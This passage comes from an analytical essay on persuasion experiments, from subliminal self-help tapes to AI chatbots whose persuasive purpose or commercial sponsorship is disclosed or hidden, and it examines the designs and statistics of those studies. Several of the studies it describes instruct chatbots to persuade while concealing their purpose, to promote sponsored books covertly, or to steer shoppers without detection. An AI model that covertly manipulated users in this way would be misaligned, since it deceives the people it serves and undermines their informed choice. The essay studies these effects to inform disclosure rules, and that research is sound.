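The ratio between the groups is more informative than the figure of one half. If about half of the self-esteem group reported a gain in self-esteem, then roughly one in six of the memory group must have reported one too, although their tapes weren't labeled for self-esteem. The label therefore accounts for a gap of about 33 percentage points, and about one in six people would have reported a gain with either label.

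Kraus, a commentator on psychotherapy, reports that Anthony Pratkanis, one of the researchers, called this an illusory placebo effect. The label changed what people said about their improvement but, unlike an ordinary placebo, had no detectable effect on their scores. The self-esteem result is surprising because self-esteem tests usually ask people how they feel about themselves, and anyone who believed the tape had worked could easily have given higher answers.

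People can have the same illusion without a label that promises a specific benefit. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation told viewers of a popular Sunday night show about Vicary's popcorn claims and announced that it would try a subliminal message, without saying what the message was. It then flashed "Phone Now" 352 times. The National Research Council committee reports that telephone use did not rise. Nearly 500 viewers wrote in, and almost half said they had felt compelled to do something. People who felt nothing had less reason to write, so the letters can't show how common the feeling was. But many of the viewers who wrote in had felt an urge to eat or drink, which shows that the content of the feeling came from what the Vicary story had led them to expect.

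In persuasion research, asking people whether a message influenced them may mostly measure what they had heard about it. The crossed design addresses this by varying the description separately from the message. Researchers can vary the labels on AI messages in the same way.

### Why everyone improved

Greenwald and colleagues called the general improvement a nonspecific placebo effect, but their design can't establish that. All four groups used a tape, so there was no comparison group without one. People often do better on a memory test the second time because of practice, and those who volunteer when their self-esteem is unusually low will tend to see it rise anyway. According to Kraus, the researchers in at least one of the experiments also phoned participants every week to encourage them to keep listening, which might have helped by itself.

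*Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes: A Search for Placebo Effects* (Merikle and Skanes, 1992) added the missing group. The participants were overweight female students and staff who believed that subliminal tapes might work. One group listened to commercial weight-loss tapes, a second listened to comparable tapes whose hidden content was unrelated to weight, and a third had no tapes. The researchers weighed everyone once a week for five weeks. All three groups lost about the same amount of weight.

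If Merikle and Skanes had stopped at two groups, they would have found that people lost weight on both the real tape and the unrelated one. The natural conclusion would have been that the hidden words did nothing and the expectation did all the work. This is how most people would explain a placebo that performs as well as the treatment. The third group rules that explanation out, or at least gives no support to it, because women with no tape to believe in lost as much weight as the others. The three groups allow three separate readings:

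| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Weight-loss tape − unrelated tape | The hidden weight-loss message |
| Unrelated tape − no tape | Expecting the tape to work, plus the routine of listening |
| No tape, change over five weeks | Everything else, such as weekly weighing |

Merikle and Skanes suggested that using the tapes regularly may simply make people more conscious of their weight. That fits the two tape groups but not the third, which used no tapes. Weekly weighing is a better candidate explanation, since all three groups had it. Confirming this would take a fourth group weighed only at the beginning and the end.

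*Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem* (Froufe and Schwartz, 2001) compared three groups who listened to tapes of music for several days with a waiting group that had no tape. The first group's music contained both audible and hidden messages, and the second group's contained only hidden messages. The third group heard plain music but believed it contained hidden messages. Self-esteem rose by a similar amount in all three tape groups but did not rise significantly in the waiting group. Froufe and Schwartz concluded that the tapes had only a placebo effect.

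The plain-music group makes it possible to test whether hidden affirmations help regardless of their topic, which the crossed design alone could not do. People who heard no message improved as much as those who did, so there is no sign of such an effect. The evidence for a placebo effect is less secure, because a significant improvement in some groups but not in another doesn't establish a difference between them, and the waiting group knew it was getting nothing.

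The two experiments may simply have measured different kinds of outcome. People's hopes don't change the reading on a bathroom scale, but they might change answers to a self-esteem questionnaire, either because people with a tape really felt better or because they thought they ought to say so. If a similar effect occurred in the experiments by Greenwald and colleagues, it must have come from using a self-improvement tape of any sort, because people whose tapes were labeled for memory also gained in self-esteem. To show that a placebo effect has occurred, researchers need a group that gets no placebo as well as one that does.

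### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

In *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) defended other kinds of subliminal effect but wrote that research had shown "convincingly" that self-help tapes don't work. That is fair if working means doing what the makers promised. One brochure told customers that if they used the tape daily, "results will come". Testing 237 people is enough to refute that promise if it means large, reliable changes, but not enough to rule out a small benefit.

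If the volunteers were evenly split between the two kinds of hidden content, pooling all three experiments would give about 118 people per group. By Lehr's rule, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of √(16/118), or about 0.37 standard deviations. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first round of tests lowers this to about 0.22.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, which many people would think worth $12.95. Without an adjustment for scores on the first tests, the pooled study had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Even with the adjustment, the study would probably have missed an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, the size found in Trappey's meta-analysis of subliminal advertising. The single experiment with 78 people could reliably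 detect only differences of at least about 0.64 standard deviations, or about 0.38 with the adjustment.

The National Research Council committee describes earlier tests by Merikle that give a separate reason to doubt that the tapes have even a small effect. He looked for hidden speech on four commercial tapes by different companies, using about 40 spectrograms (charts of the frequencies in a sound), and found no sign of speech in any of them. Since a spectrogram can miss very faint speech, he also asked people to tell apart two commercial tapes that were identical except that, according to the maker, only one had a hidden message. They could not do it reliably.

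These were only a handful of tapes, and others may have been better. But if nobody can detect a message under any conditions, there is little reason to think it influences anyone. That counts against the products, but it also makes the experiments less informative about subliminal persuasion in general. The committee found "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" for claims that the tapes enhance human performance, but left open what a tape with detectable messages might do.

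### The missing audible version

Neither Greenwald and colleagues nor Merikle and Skanes had a group that could hear the message, so their designs don't measure the effect of concealing it. They test whether the hidden content has any effect, compared with other hidden content or with no tape.

Froufe and Schwartz came closest to testing the effect of concealment, but their audible tape also contained the hidden messages. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of adding audible messages to hidden ones, which made no apparent difference. Even if they had used an audible tape without the hidden messages, we could have learned little about concealment from the result, because neither tape did better than plain music and so there was no effect for concealment to strengthen or weaken.

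A simpler laboratory task gives a clearer comparison. Cheesman and Merikle (1984) had people name a patch of colour as fast as they could after a colour word flashed up. When people could see the word clearly, they were about 95 milliseconds faster if it matched the colour than if it did not. When they said they could not see the word but still guessed it correctly 66% of the time (chance was 25%), the advantage was about 40 milliseconds. When their guesses were no better than chance, it was less than 10 milliseconds. Hiding the word did not strengthen its effect on this task. Awareness was not the only difference, however, because people also had longer to process the visible words before a mask of random letters replaced them.

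The committee listed whether that holds for self-esteem among the questions for future research. Each copy of *Building Self-Confidence* came with a printed script of its hidden sentences, and the brochure said that many customers found it very helpful to read the script aloud before bed. Those customers received the overt message as well as the subliminal one, which makes their testimonials even harder to interpret. Researchers could have used the script to make the comparison they lacked, by recording it over the same surf sounds, loud enough to hear.

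## The same chatbot with its persuasive purpose hidden or disclosed

People who use AI to persuade can hide three things from their audience. They can hide that there is a message at all, for example by flashing a slogan on a cinema screen too briefly to read. They can hide that an AI wrote the message. Or they can disclose the AI but hide that its purpose is to persuade, in which case people who know they are talking to a machine may still take it for a neutral source of information.

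The text in a chat window is hard to miss, so chatbot experiments mostly hide the AI's authorship or its purpose. A message can still go unnoticed inside something else, such as product recommendations or autocomplete suggestions. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but not to disclose what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

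### One chatbot, three groups

In the week before that rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure. They asked 1,500 UK adults to rate one of 60 policy proposals from 0 to 100. Each participant then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated the proposal again. Using a prompt from an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), they instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

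The control group went straight to the chat. The label group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the label throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same card with an added disclosure that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The disclosure also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its prompt and said that the chatbot had instructions not to admit any of this.

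| Group | What people learned beforehand | Average rating before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 51.3 | +12.6 |
| Label | They would be talking to an AI | 49.6 | +13.1 |
| Intent disclosure | The same, plus the AI's purpose and instructions | 49.3 | +6.3 |

The label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's starting ratings, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the gap between the label and control groups at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The table shows a half-point gap because the label group started 1.7 points lower, and in their model, people who start one point lower move about 0.3 points further.

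The label passed the equivalence test, for which they had set a limit of 3.7 points in advance. That limit is rather generous, since 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the 12.6-point shift. But the interval would also have fitted within a limit of 2.1 points, so the data rule out a reduction of more than about a sixth.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems because the statistical model pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average.

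### How closely the groups matched

The label and intent groups come close to a matched comparison between a covert and an overt version. Both groups saw a card, waited ten seconds and had a banner above and below the chat. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot couldn't argue harder with one group than with the other. About 8% of each group dropped out after reaching the policy question, not significantly more than the 6.3% in the control group.

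The conversations still differed, because a chatbot responds to what people write. In the intent group, 15.5% of participants used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of the label group. The intent group also stayed slightly longer and received about nine factual claims per conversation, compared with a little over eight in the other groups. These differences are consequences of the disclosure, so they don't bias the comparison. They also show that leaving early and hearing fewer arguments can't explain why the informed participants' opinions changed less. But measuring how disclosure changes people's reaction to identical words would require a fixed text.

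Many people in the control group evidently worked out what the chatbot was doing without a disclosure. After the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured participants' *persuasion knowledge*, meaning their awareness that someone was trying to persuade them and of how. The idea comes from a 1994 model by Friestad and Wright, in which recognising an attempt at persuasion helps people resist it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the control group averaged about 4.6 and the intent group about 5.2.

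Only 79% of the intent group correctly recalled the disclosure at the end, so the measured gap may be too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among those who remembered it because of the card. They divided a 6.66-point difference between the groups (from a slightly different analysis) by 0.777, the difference in the share of each group who reported seeing an intent disclosure. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who later forgot it, which is doubtful.

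### What else the disclosure might have changed

The card disclosed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to hide that purpose, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these elements. The instruction makes the result especially hard to interpret because disclosing it exposes a deception. People may resist that more strongly than they would resist honest advocacy, such as a canvasser saying at the door that she wants their vote.

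The other answers are consistent with this. Compared with the label group, the intent group found the conversation more manipulative, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, but they were not significantly angrier. A fourth group could be given the same chatbot and a card that disclosed only the chatbot's purpose. If that group's opinions shifted by more than 6.3 points, some of the reduction must have come from the other elements.

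A demand effect is also possible, because only the intent group learned about the persuasion beforehand. The final ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a demand effect of 0.21 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis of deliberate cues, would be 5.7 points. That is most of the measured reduction.

Such an effect could work in either direction, however, because the card revealed what the chatbot was supposed to achieve, not what the researchers expected. Typing out objections takes more effort than moving a slider, so the increase in open disagreement is some evidence of real resistance. Better evidence would come from a choice in which participants could lose something, or from asking for their opinions again weeks later.

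### What "half" is half of

Every group had a persuasive conversation, so the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change rather than a total effect. Any drift between the two ratings cancels out of the 6.83-point difference, but it affects the claim that disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half.

Suppose ratings would have risen by 3 points without any persuasive conversation. The total effects would then be 9.6 points for the control group and 3.3 for the intent group, so disclosure would have reduced the persuasive effect by about two-thirds. If ratings would instead have fallen by 2 points, the total effects would be 14.6 and 8.3 points, and the reduction would be 43%. A no-message baseline would make it possible to calculate the actual reduction.

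The researchers also chose issues on which the earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion, so 12.6 points is not a typical shift for political topics. Participants had to complete at least two rounds, whereas outside an experiment a disclosure might make people close the window immediately, which would protect them more than these figures suggest. But people might also get used to such disclosures and stop reading them.

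### General warnings

In psychology, *forewarning* means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, Orchinik and Rand tested a broad warning of this kind in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. They did not tell participants that the chatbot they were about to use had such instructions.

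The first experiment was about housing policy and the second covered 15 political questions. The general warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%). The figure was 48.1% when a more specific warning from the second experiment was included. The warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, less than a third of the 6.83-point reduction from the intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, although the percentage reductions were similar.

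The percentages are also hard to interpret because the chatbot argued against each person's starting position unless that position was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without hearing an argument, and here that drift would count as persuasion. Orchinik and Rand point out that the differences between the warned and unwarned groups are clean estimates of the warning's effect, but the before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. If some of the control group's change was drift, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages suggest.

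In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and which side it would take. This specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93), and the general warning alone reduced it by 3.23 (−0.04 to 6.51). The difference between the two was not significant, but the intervals are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a modest additional benefit from disclosing the chatbot's actual purpose.

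If a general warning works as well as a specific one, people may need only a reminder that a chatbot can have an agenda. But the general warning also said that AI answers aren't always accurate or balanced. Participants may have discounted the arguments because they expected mistakes, without thinking about the chatbot's purpose. To test this, researchers could warn another group only about unintentional mistakes.

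### Suspecting the chatbot of taking sides

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) includes a control of roughly this kind. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view among economists in three rounds of conversation.

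Before the conversation, the control group saw a blank screen. Another group read an even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, and read about his political donations or statements. The researchers used only real photographs and facts about Altman, and they found suitable ones for both Democrats and Republicans.

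On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 points after the heavier one. The warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%), respectively. Both weakened persuasion significantly more than the even-handed caution did, so the effect cannot come entirely from reading a caution about AI. The claim that the chatbot favoured the other side must have contributed.

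People who got the heavier warning wrote more and argued more, much like the participants in the UK experiment who knew the chatbot's purpose. None of the warnings mentioned that ChatGPT had instructions to persuade, so the study shows how people respond when they suspect a chatbot's motives but haven't been told its purpose.

People who are suspicious of a chatbot do not always resist its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels of increasing severity with no label among 2,610 people who used a sycophantic chatbot. A plain AI label did not significantly change how people saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made it seem less objective but had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. This may be because a sycophantic chatbot tells people what they would like to believe, so they have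 little reason to argue back.

### When people think a human is talking

The UK experiment can't show whether knowing that they are talking to an AI affects how people respond, because nearly all participants knew, with or without a label. At least 98% of each group, including the control group, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the control group, 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label, although they had not seen one. To test whether hiding the AI's identity makes it more persuasive, researchers need some participants who believe that a human is writing to them.

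*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure with fixed text. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Every group read the same words, so the conditions matched more closely than they could in a live conversation. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and the message was 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one (−0.80 to 2.89).

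Gallegos and colleagues describe the persuasive effects as nearly equivalent. That is reasonable when comparing the AI label with no label, where the interval rules out differences of more than about 2 points. It is a bit strong when comparing the AI label with the human label, where the interval allows a gap of nearly 3 points, about 30% of the average shift. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the estimated gap was 1.82 points (−0.10 to 3.74). Both labels claimed expertise, so the result may not apply to a plain "AI-generated" label.

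The relevant comparison depends on the question. Gallegos and colleagues argue that someone assessing a labelling law should compare the AI label with no label, because human-written text would carry no label under most proposals. For a campaign that passes off its chatbot as a person, the relevant comparison is between the human label, which is the covert version, and the AI label, which is the overt one.

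Experiments with live conversations have produced conflicting results on that second comparison. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of 955 participants held. They introduced the chatbot as either an AI or an "expert", and found no significant difference in how far people's confidence in the belief fell. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, favoured the model without any effect of the introduction or the chatbot's tone by about 518,000 to 1. The other model had six extra terms, so the factor is only about 9 to 1 per term if spread evenly across them.

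Some participants in the "expert" group also suspected that they had talked to an AI. Their later written answers showed that 45% thought they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the results held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

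Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a substantial difference when they repeated this kind of experiment with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. People's confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The adjusted gap was 5.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). Unlike the other studies, this one had an active control group, who chatted with the AI about their experiences with the fire department. That group's confidence rose by 0.8 points, which suggests little drift between the two ratings, at least for beliefs of this kind.

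The difference between the effects of the human and AI labels is less certain than its interval suggests. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and only the group with the human label could lose people this way. The roughly 180 people who remained in that group may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had been kept and had not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been just under 9 points instead of 13, not far above the 7 points in the AI group. If they had reacted like the AI group, it would have been about 11. The researchers found no difference in starting beliefs between the people they excluded and those they kept, but starting beliefs are a poor predictor of how easily someone is persuaded.

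Hiding an AI's identity therefore has a small or uncertain effect on persuasion. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes. Some earlier studies reported a clear penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But these judgments measure what people think of an argument, and people may dislike its source and still change their minds.

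Labels can matter more for other kinds of content. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture often persuades because it looks like a record of something that happened, and the label undermines that, whereas the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

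Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators of persuasive chatbots look to the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. These rules require political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors, but they do not cover chatbots. Extending that approach to chatbots would mean disclosing their purpose as well as their identity, much as a "Sponsored" label does for a product. Because this disclosure depends on what the chatbot's operator chooses to report, they argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

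## A shopping assistant that promotes products openly or secretly

Online shops already label paid search results "Sponsored", so regulators could extend the practice to chatbots that recommend products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a label works when an AI does the selling. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to each choose an ebook from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software treated a random fifth of the books they saw as sponsored.

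In the search placement condition, people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the chat placement condition, they told a chatbot what they wanted and it showed them five books, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three conditions, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself and had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book:

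- In the chat persuasion condition, it also had instructions never to reveal that it was doing this.
- In the labelled condition, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and "Sponsored" appeared next to those books.
- In the subtle condition, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five AI models, chosen at random.

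| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance (20%) | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled | 55.5% | 35.5 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle | 40.7% | 20.7 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

### A baseline without a control group

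All five groups shopped with some form of promotion, but the experiment still has a no-message baseline. A shopper will like some of the five books better than others, but the sponsored book is picked at random, so her favourite has a one in five chance of being the sponsored one. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would therefore choose a sponsored book.

This baseline has the advantage over a control group of having no sampling error, but it depends on the random draw. If publishers had paid to promote their bestsellers, 40% of people might have chosen a sponsored book without any encouragement, and only a group that saw no promotion could have shown this.

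Promotion in the chat persuasion condition had a total effect of 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 points. Some of this may come from listing the sponsored book first, which alone had an effect of 6.8 points in the chat placement condition. The remaining 34.4 points come from telling the model to persuade and letting it write the descriptions.

Salvi and colleagues report that AI persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen with search placement, from 22.4% to 61.2%, but the two groups differed in both the interface and the descriptions. They conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters more than the chat format, and the small, non-significant gap between the two placement conditions supports this. However, no group saw the persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page. If glowing text about one book and dull text about the others worked just as well there, the effect would come from the biased descriptions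 rather than the conversation.

### What the label did

The chat persuasion and labelled conditions deliver roughly the same message, covertly in the first and openly in the second. The effect of concealment is 61.2 − 55.5 = 5.7 points. The result with the labelled chatbot was still 35.5 points above chance, compared with 41.2 for the covert one, so about 86% of the effect remained.

The difference was not significant, and Salvi and colleagues write that standard transparency measures "do remarkably little" to weaken the effect, but the data don't show this clearly. The two rates have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of their difference is √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from roughly −12.5 to +1.1 points, so the label could have removed about 30% of the chatbot's influence or slightly increased it. Correcting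 for the ten comparisons between conditions widens the interval to between −15.2 and +3.8.

The researchers planned for about 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 points, the number Lehr's rule gives when about half of people choose each way. Detecting a difference of 5.7 points would take about 1,200 per group. An equivalence test would have failed with any limit below about 11 points. So the experiment shows that most people still choose the promoted book when it is labeled, but it doesn't show that the label makes no difference.

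The wording in the two conditions was similar. Descriptions of sponsored books were longer than those of other books by 67 words without the label and 64 words with it, and the models used nearly the same persuasive techniques. With the label, however, they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may have offset some of the label's effect.

The average also hides a difference between models. With four of the models, people chose sponsored books less often when there was a label, by about 10 points on average. With GPT-5.2, they chose them more often, 60.0% of the time with a label and 47.6% without. This could easily be chance, since each model had only about 80 people per condition. But the models also had different instructions in the two conditions. In the unlabelled one, they were instructed to deceive people, and GPT-5.2 may have promoted the books less forcefully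 as a result. If so, its result combines the label's effect on shoppers with the instructions' effect on the chatbot.

A "Sponsored" label might also do little because it gives shoppers a reason to discount praise for one book but doesn't reveal that the chatbot has undersold the other four. Of the techniques Salvi and colleagues examined, the two most strongly associated with successful persuasion were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly.

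### Two studies run three weeks apart

The five conditions ran in two rounds, not as a single randomised experiment. The search placement, chat placement and chat persuasion conditions ran from 19 to 26 January 2026, with 1,209 people. The labelled and subtle conditions ran from 9 to 11 February, with 803. The paper says at one point that participants were randomly assigned to one of five conditions, but January participants could not have been assigned to a February condition.

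Random assignment makes the groups within each study comparable, such as chat persuasion and chat placement, or the labelled and subtle conditions. But the label's effect is measured by comparing groups across the two studies. Both studies recruited through the same website with the same screening questions, so these groups were probably similar, but the confidence interval does not account for any difference between them.

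Even a small difference between the groups would noticeably bias the estimate of the label's effect. If the February participants were slightly easier to persuade, and 65% of them would have chosen a sponsored book without a label, the label's true effect would be 9.5 points instead of 5.7. If only 57% would have, it would be 1.5 points. The 20.5-point gap between chat persuasion and the subtle condition also comes from comparing participants across the two studies, but it is too large to be explained by a modest difference between the groups.

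The chance baseline is unaffected because the software drew the sponsored books at random in both studies, so each condition's total effect is valid for the people who took part in it. To compare the conditions properly, the researchers could have repeated the unlabelled chat persuasion condition in February with about 400 more people.

### Hiding a message and asking for a subtler one

The sign of the estimated concealment effect depends on which condition is treated as the covert version. The subtle condition looks like the natural choice, and comparing it with the labelled (overt) condition gives 40.7 − 55.5 = −14.8 points, which would suggest that secrecy makes persuasion much weaker. Using the ordinary chat persuasion condition instead gives +5.7 points.

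The reason is that the subtle chatbot described the books differently. It was instructed to avoid suspicion and keep the descriptions similar in length. Its instructions also lacked a line, used in the other two persuasion conditions, that encouraged the model to be explicit and push hard. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than the others, down from 67 in the chat persuasion condition. It tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 33 percentage points more often than other books, down from 65, and gave other books flat descriptions 8 points more often than sponsored ones, down from 42.

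The ordinary chat persuasion condition was secret, as was the subtle one. People in both groups saw no label, and both chatbots had instructions never to mention sponsorship. Comparing them therefore shows what happens when a model writes less blatant promotion, which fewer people notice. The subtle and labelled conditions differ in both wording and disclosure.

Salvi and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. After they adjusted for the persuasive techniques and several measures of language, the gap between the chat persuasion and subtle conditions shrank from 20.5 points to less than 2, so weaker wording could explain nearly all of it. But the interval for the remaining gap runs from about −13 to +10 points, so something else could still have a sizeable effect. They also didn't assign the techniques at random. For example, a model may personalise more when someone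 describes their tastes in detail, and such people may be easier to persuade anyway.

The subtle condition is still the right one for some purposes. A company that wanted to promote products without getting caught would give its chatbot similar instructions. The experiment estimates that the company would keep about half of the effect above chance, while the share of people who report bias would fall from 22.3% to 14.6%. This supports the claim that an AI can influence shoppers covertly, but it doesn't show that the covertness causes the influence.

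### The same words with and without disclosure

Separating wording from secrecy takes four groups, and the experiment has three of them:

| | No disclosure | Warning and "Sponsored" label |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong wording** | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| **Subtle wording** | 40.7% | Not tested |

Adding the missing group would help, but the chatbot's words would also have to be the same in both columns, and the surest way to do that is to record them in advance. Researchers could write 20 common requests, such as "a funny novel for a long flight", and save a strong and a subtle set of recommendations for each. New participants would pick a request and see the saved transcript, with or without the warning and label. To preserve the 20% baseline, the researchers would need five versions of each transcript, one promoting each of the five books.

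As in the crossed design for self-help tapes, comparing the columns would then give the effect of disclosure, and comparing the rows would give the effect of wording. With 600 people in each group, or 2,400 in total, the experiment could reliably detect an average disclosure effect of 5.7 points. Detecting whether disclosure reduces the effect of strong wording by 5.7 points more than it reduces the effect of subtle wording would take four times as many people.

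Participants can't ask follow-up questions of a saved transcript, so this design would miss whatever live conversation adds. A second experiment could use live conversations and give the model the same instructions in every group. As in the UK experiment on political chatbots, the model would have no information about who had seen the disclosure.

### Who noticed the promotion

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had then identified the books they thought the system favoured. Each participant's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Detection accuracy is the average score of everyone in the condition.

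Most of the low scores come from people who answered no to the first question. People who noticed something were usually right about what it was. In the chat persuasion condition, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, and even in the subtle condition 68.0% were.

People who reported no bias were not necessarily unaware of the promotion. In the labelled condition, people had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" next to the promoted books, yet about 60% of them reported no bias. Some had probably forgotten or ignored the label, and others may have noticed it but not thought of an advertisement as bias. If the question misses so many people who had been told about the promotion, it probably also misses some who worked it out for themselves.

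As with flashed words, a stricter test would ask everyone, including those who noticed nothing, to guess which of the five books the system was promoting. If people were unaware of the promotion, they would be right about 20% of the time. Some would name the book they had chosen, though, so the test would work better on a separate group who read the recommendations without choosing a book.

Software may not detect secret promotion much better than people do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that existing detectors can identify advertising text inserted into a chatbot's answer, but that the evidence for this doesn't cover subtler framing. In the book experiment, every recommendation was a legitimate answer to the shopper's request, and the promotion lay largely in differences between the descriptions.

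### How much people cared about the book

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a $1 bonus. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the money.

But in every condition, most people preferred $1 to a book that typically cost about $7. If they cared so little about the book, which one they picked may have been easy to change. The same chatbot might have far less influence over someone buying a laptop. The rates for chat persuasion and search placement were similar, but the estimate of the difference was also imprecise, at +4.6 points with a corrected interval from −4.7 to +13.8.

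The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points in the search condition. In the chat persuasion condition, it fell from 37.6% to 32.4%, so about one in seven of those who had kept their book effectively changed their minds.

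The fall was just as large in the labelled condition, although those people already knew about the sponsorship. They may have learned from the explanation how hard the chatbot had been pushing, which the label did not show. Alternatively, some people may have wanted to show disapproval after learning that the study was about manipulation. Such a demand effect is less likely with a real payment than with an opinion question, but people who showed disapproval this way gave up at most a book they barely wanted.

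### Other experiments on hidden promotion

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, instead compared steering people towards one product with steering them towards another. Their GPT-4 shopping assistant discussed products A and B with each participant, and tried to steer some towards A and others towards B without their noticing. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice. Reversing the direction of steering changed the choices of about 36% of participants.

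That figure combines a push towards A with a push towards B. If both were equally strong, each would have moved choices by about 18 points compared with a neutral assistant. A neutral group would show whether they were. The 36% therefore isn't comparable with the 41.2 points in the book experiment, which measure a push in one direction from a neutral baseline.

About 39% of the participants did not notice the steering, and the effect was stronger among them than among those who did. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice, so this difference doesn't show that unnoticed persuasion works better. Someone who already prefers product A is more likely to notice an assistant that argues for product B than one that argues for A. Those who don't notice will therefore tend to be people who already wanted the promoted product, and their choices will match the steering even if it had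 no effect on them.

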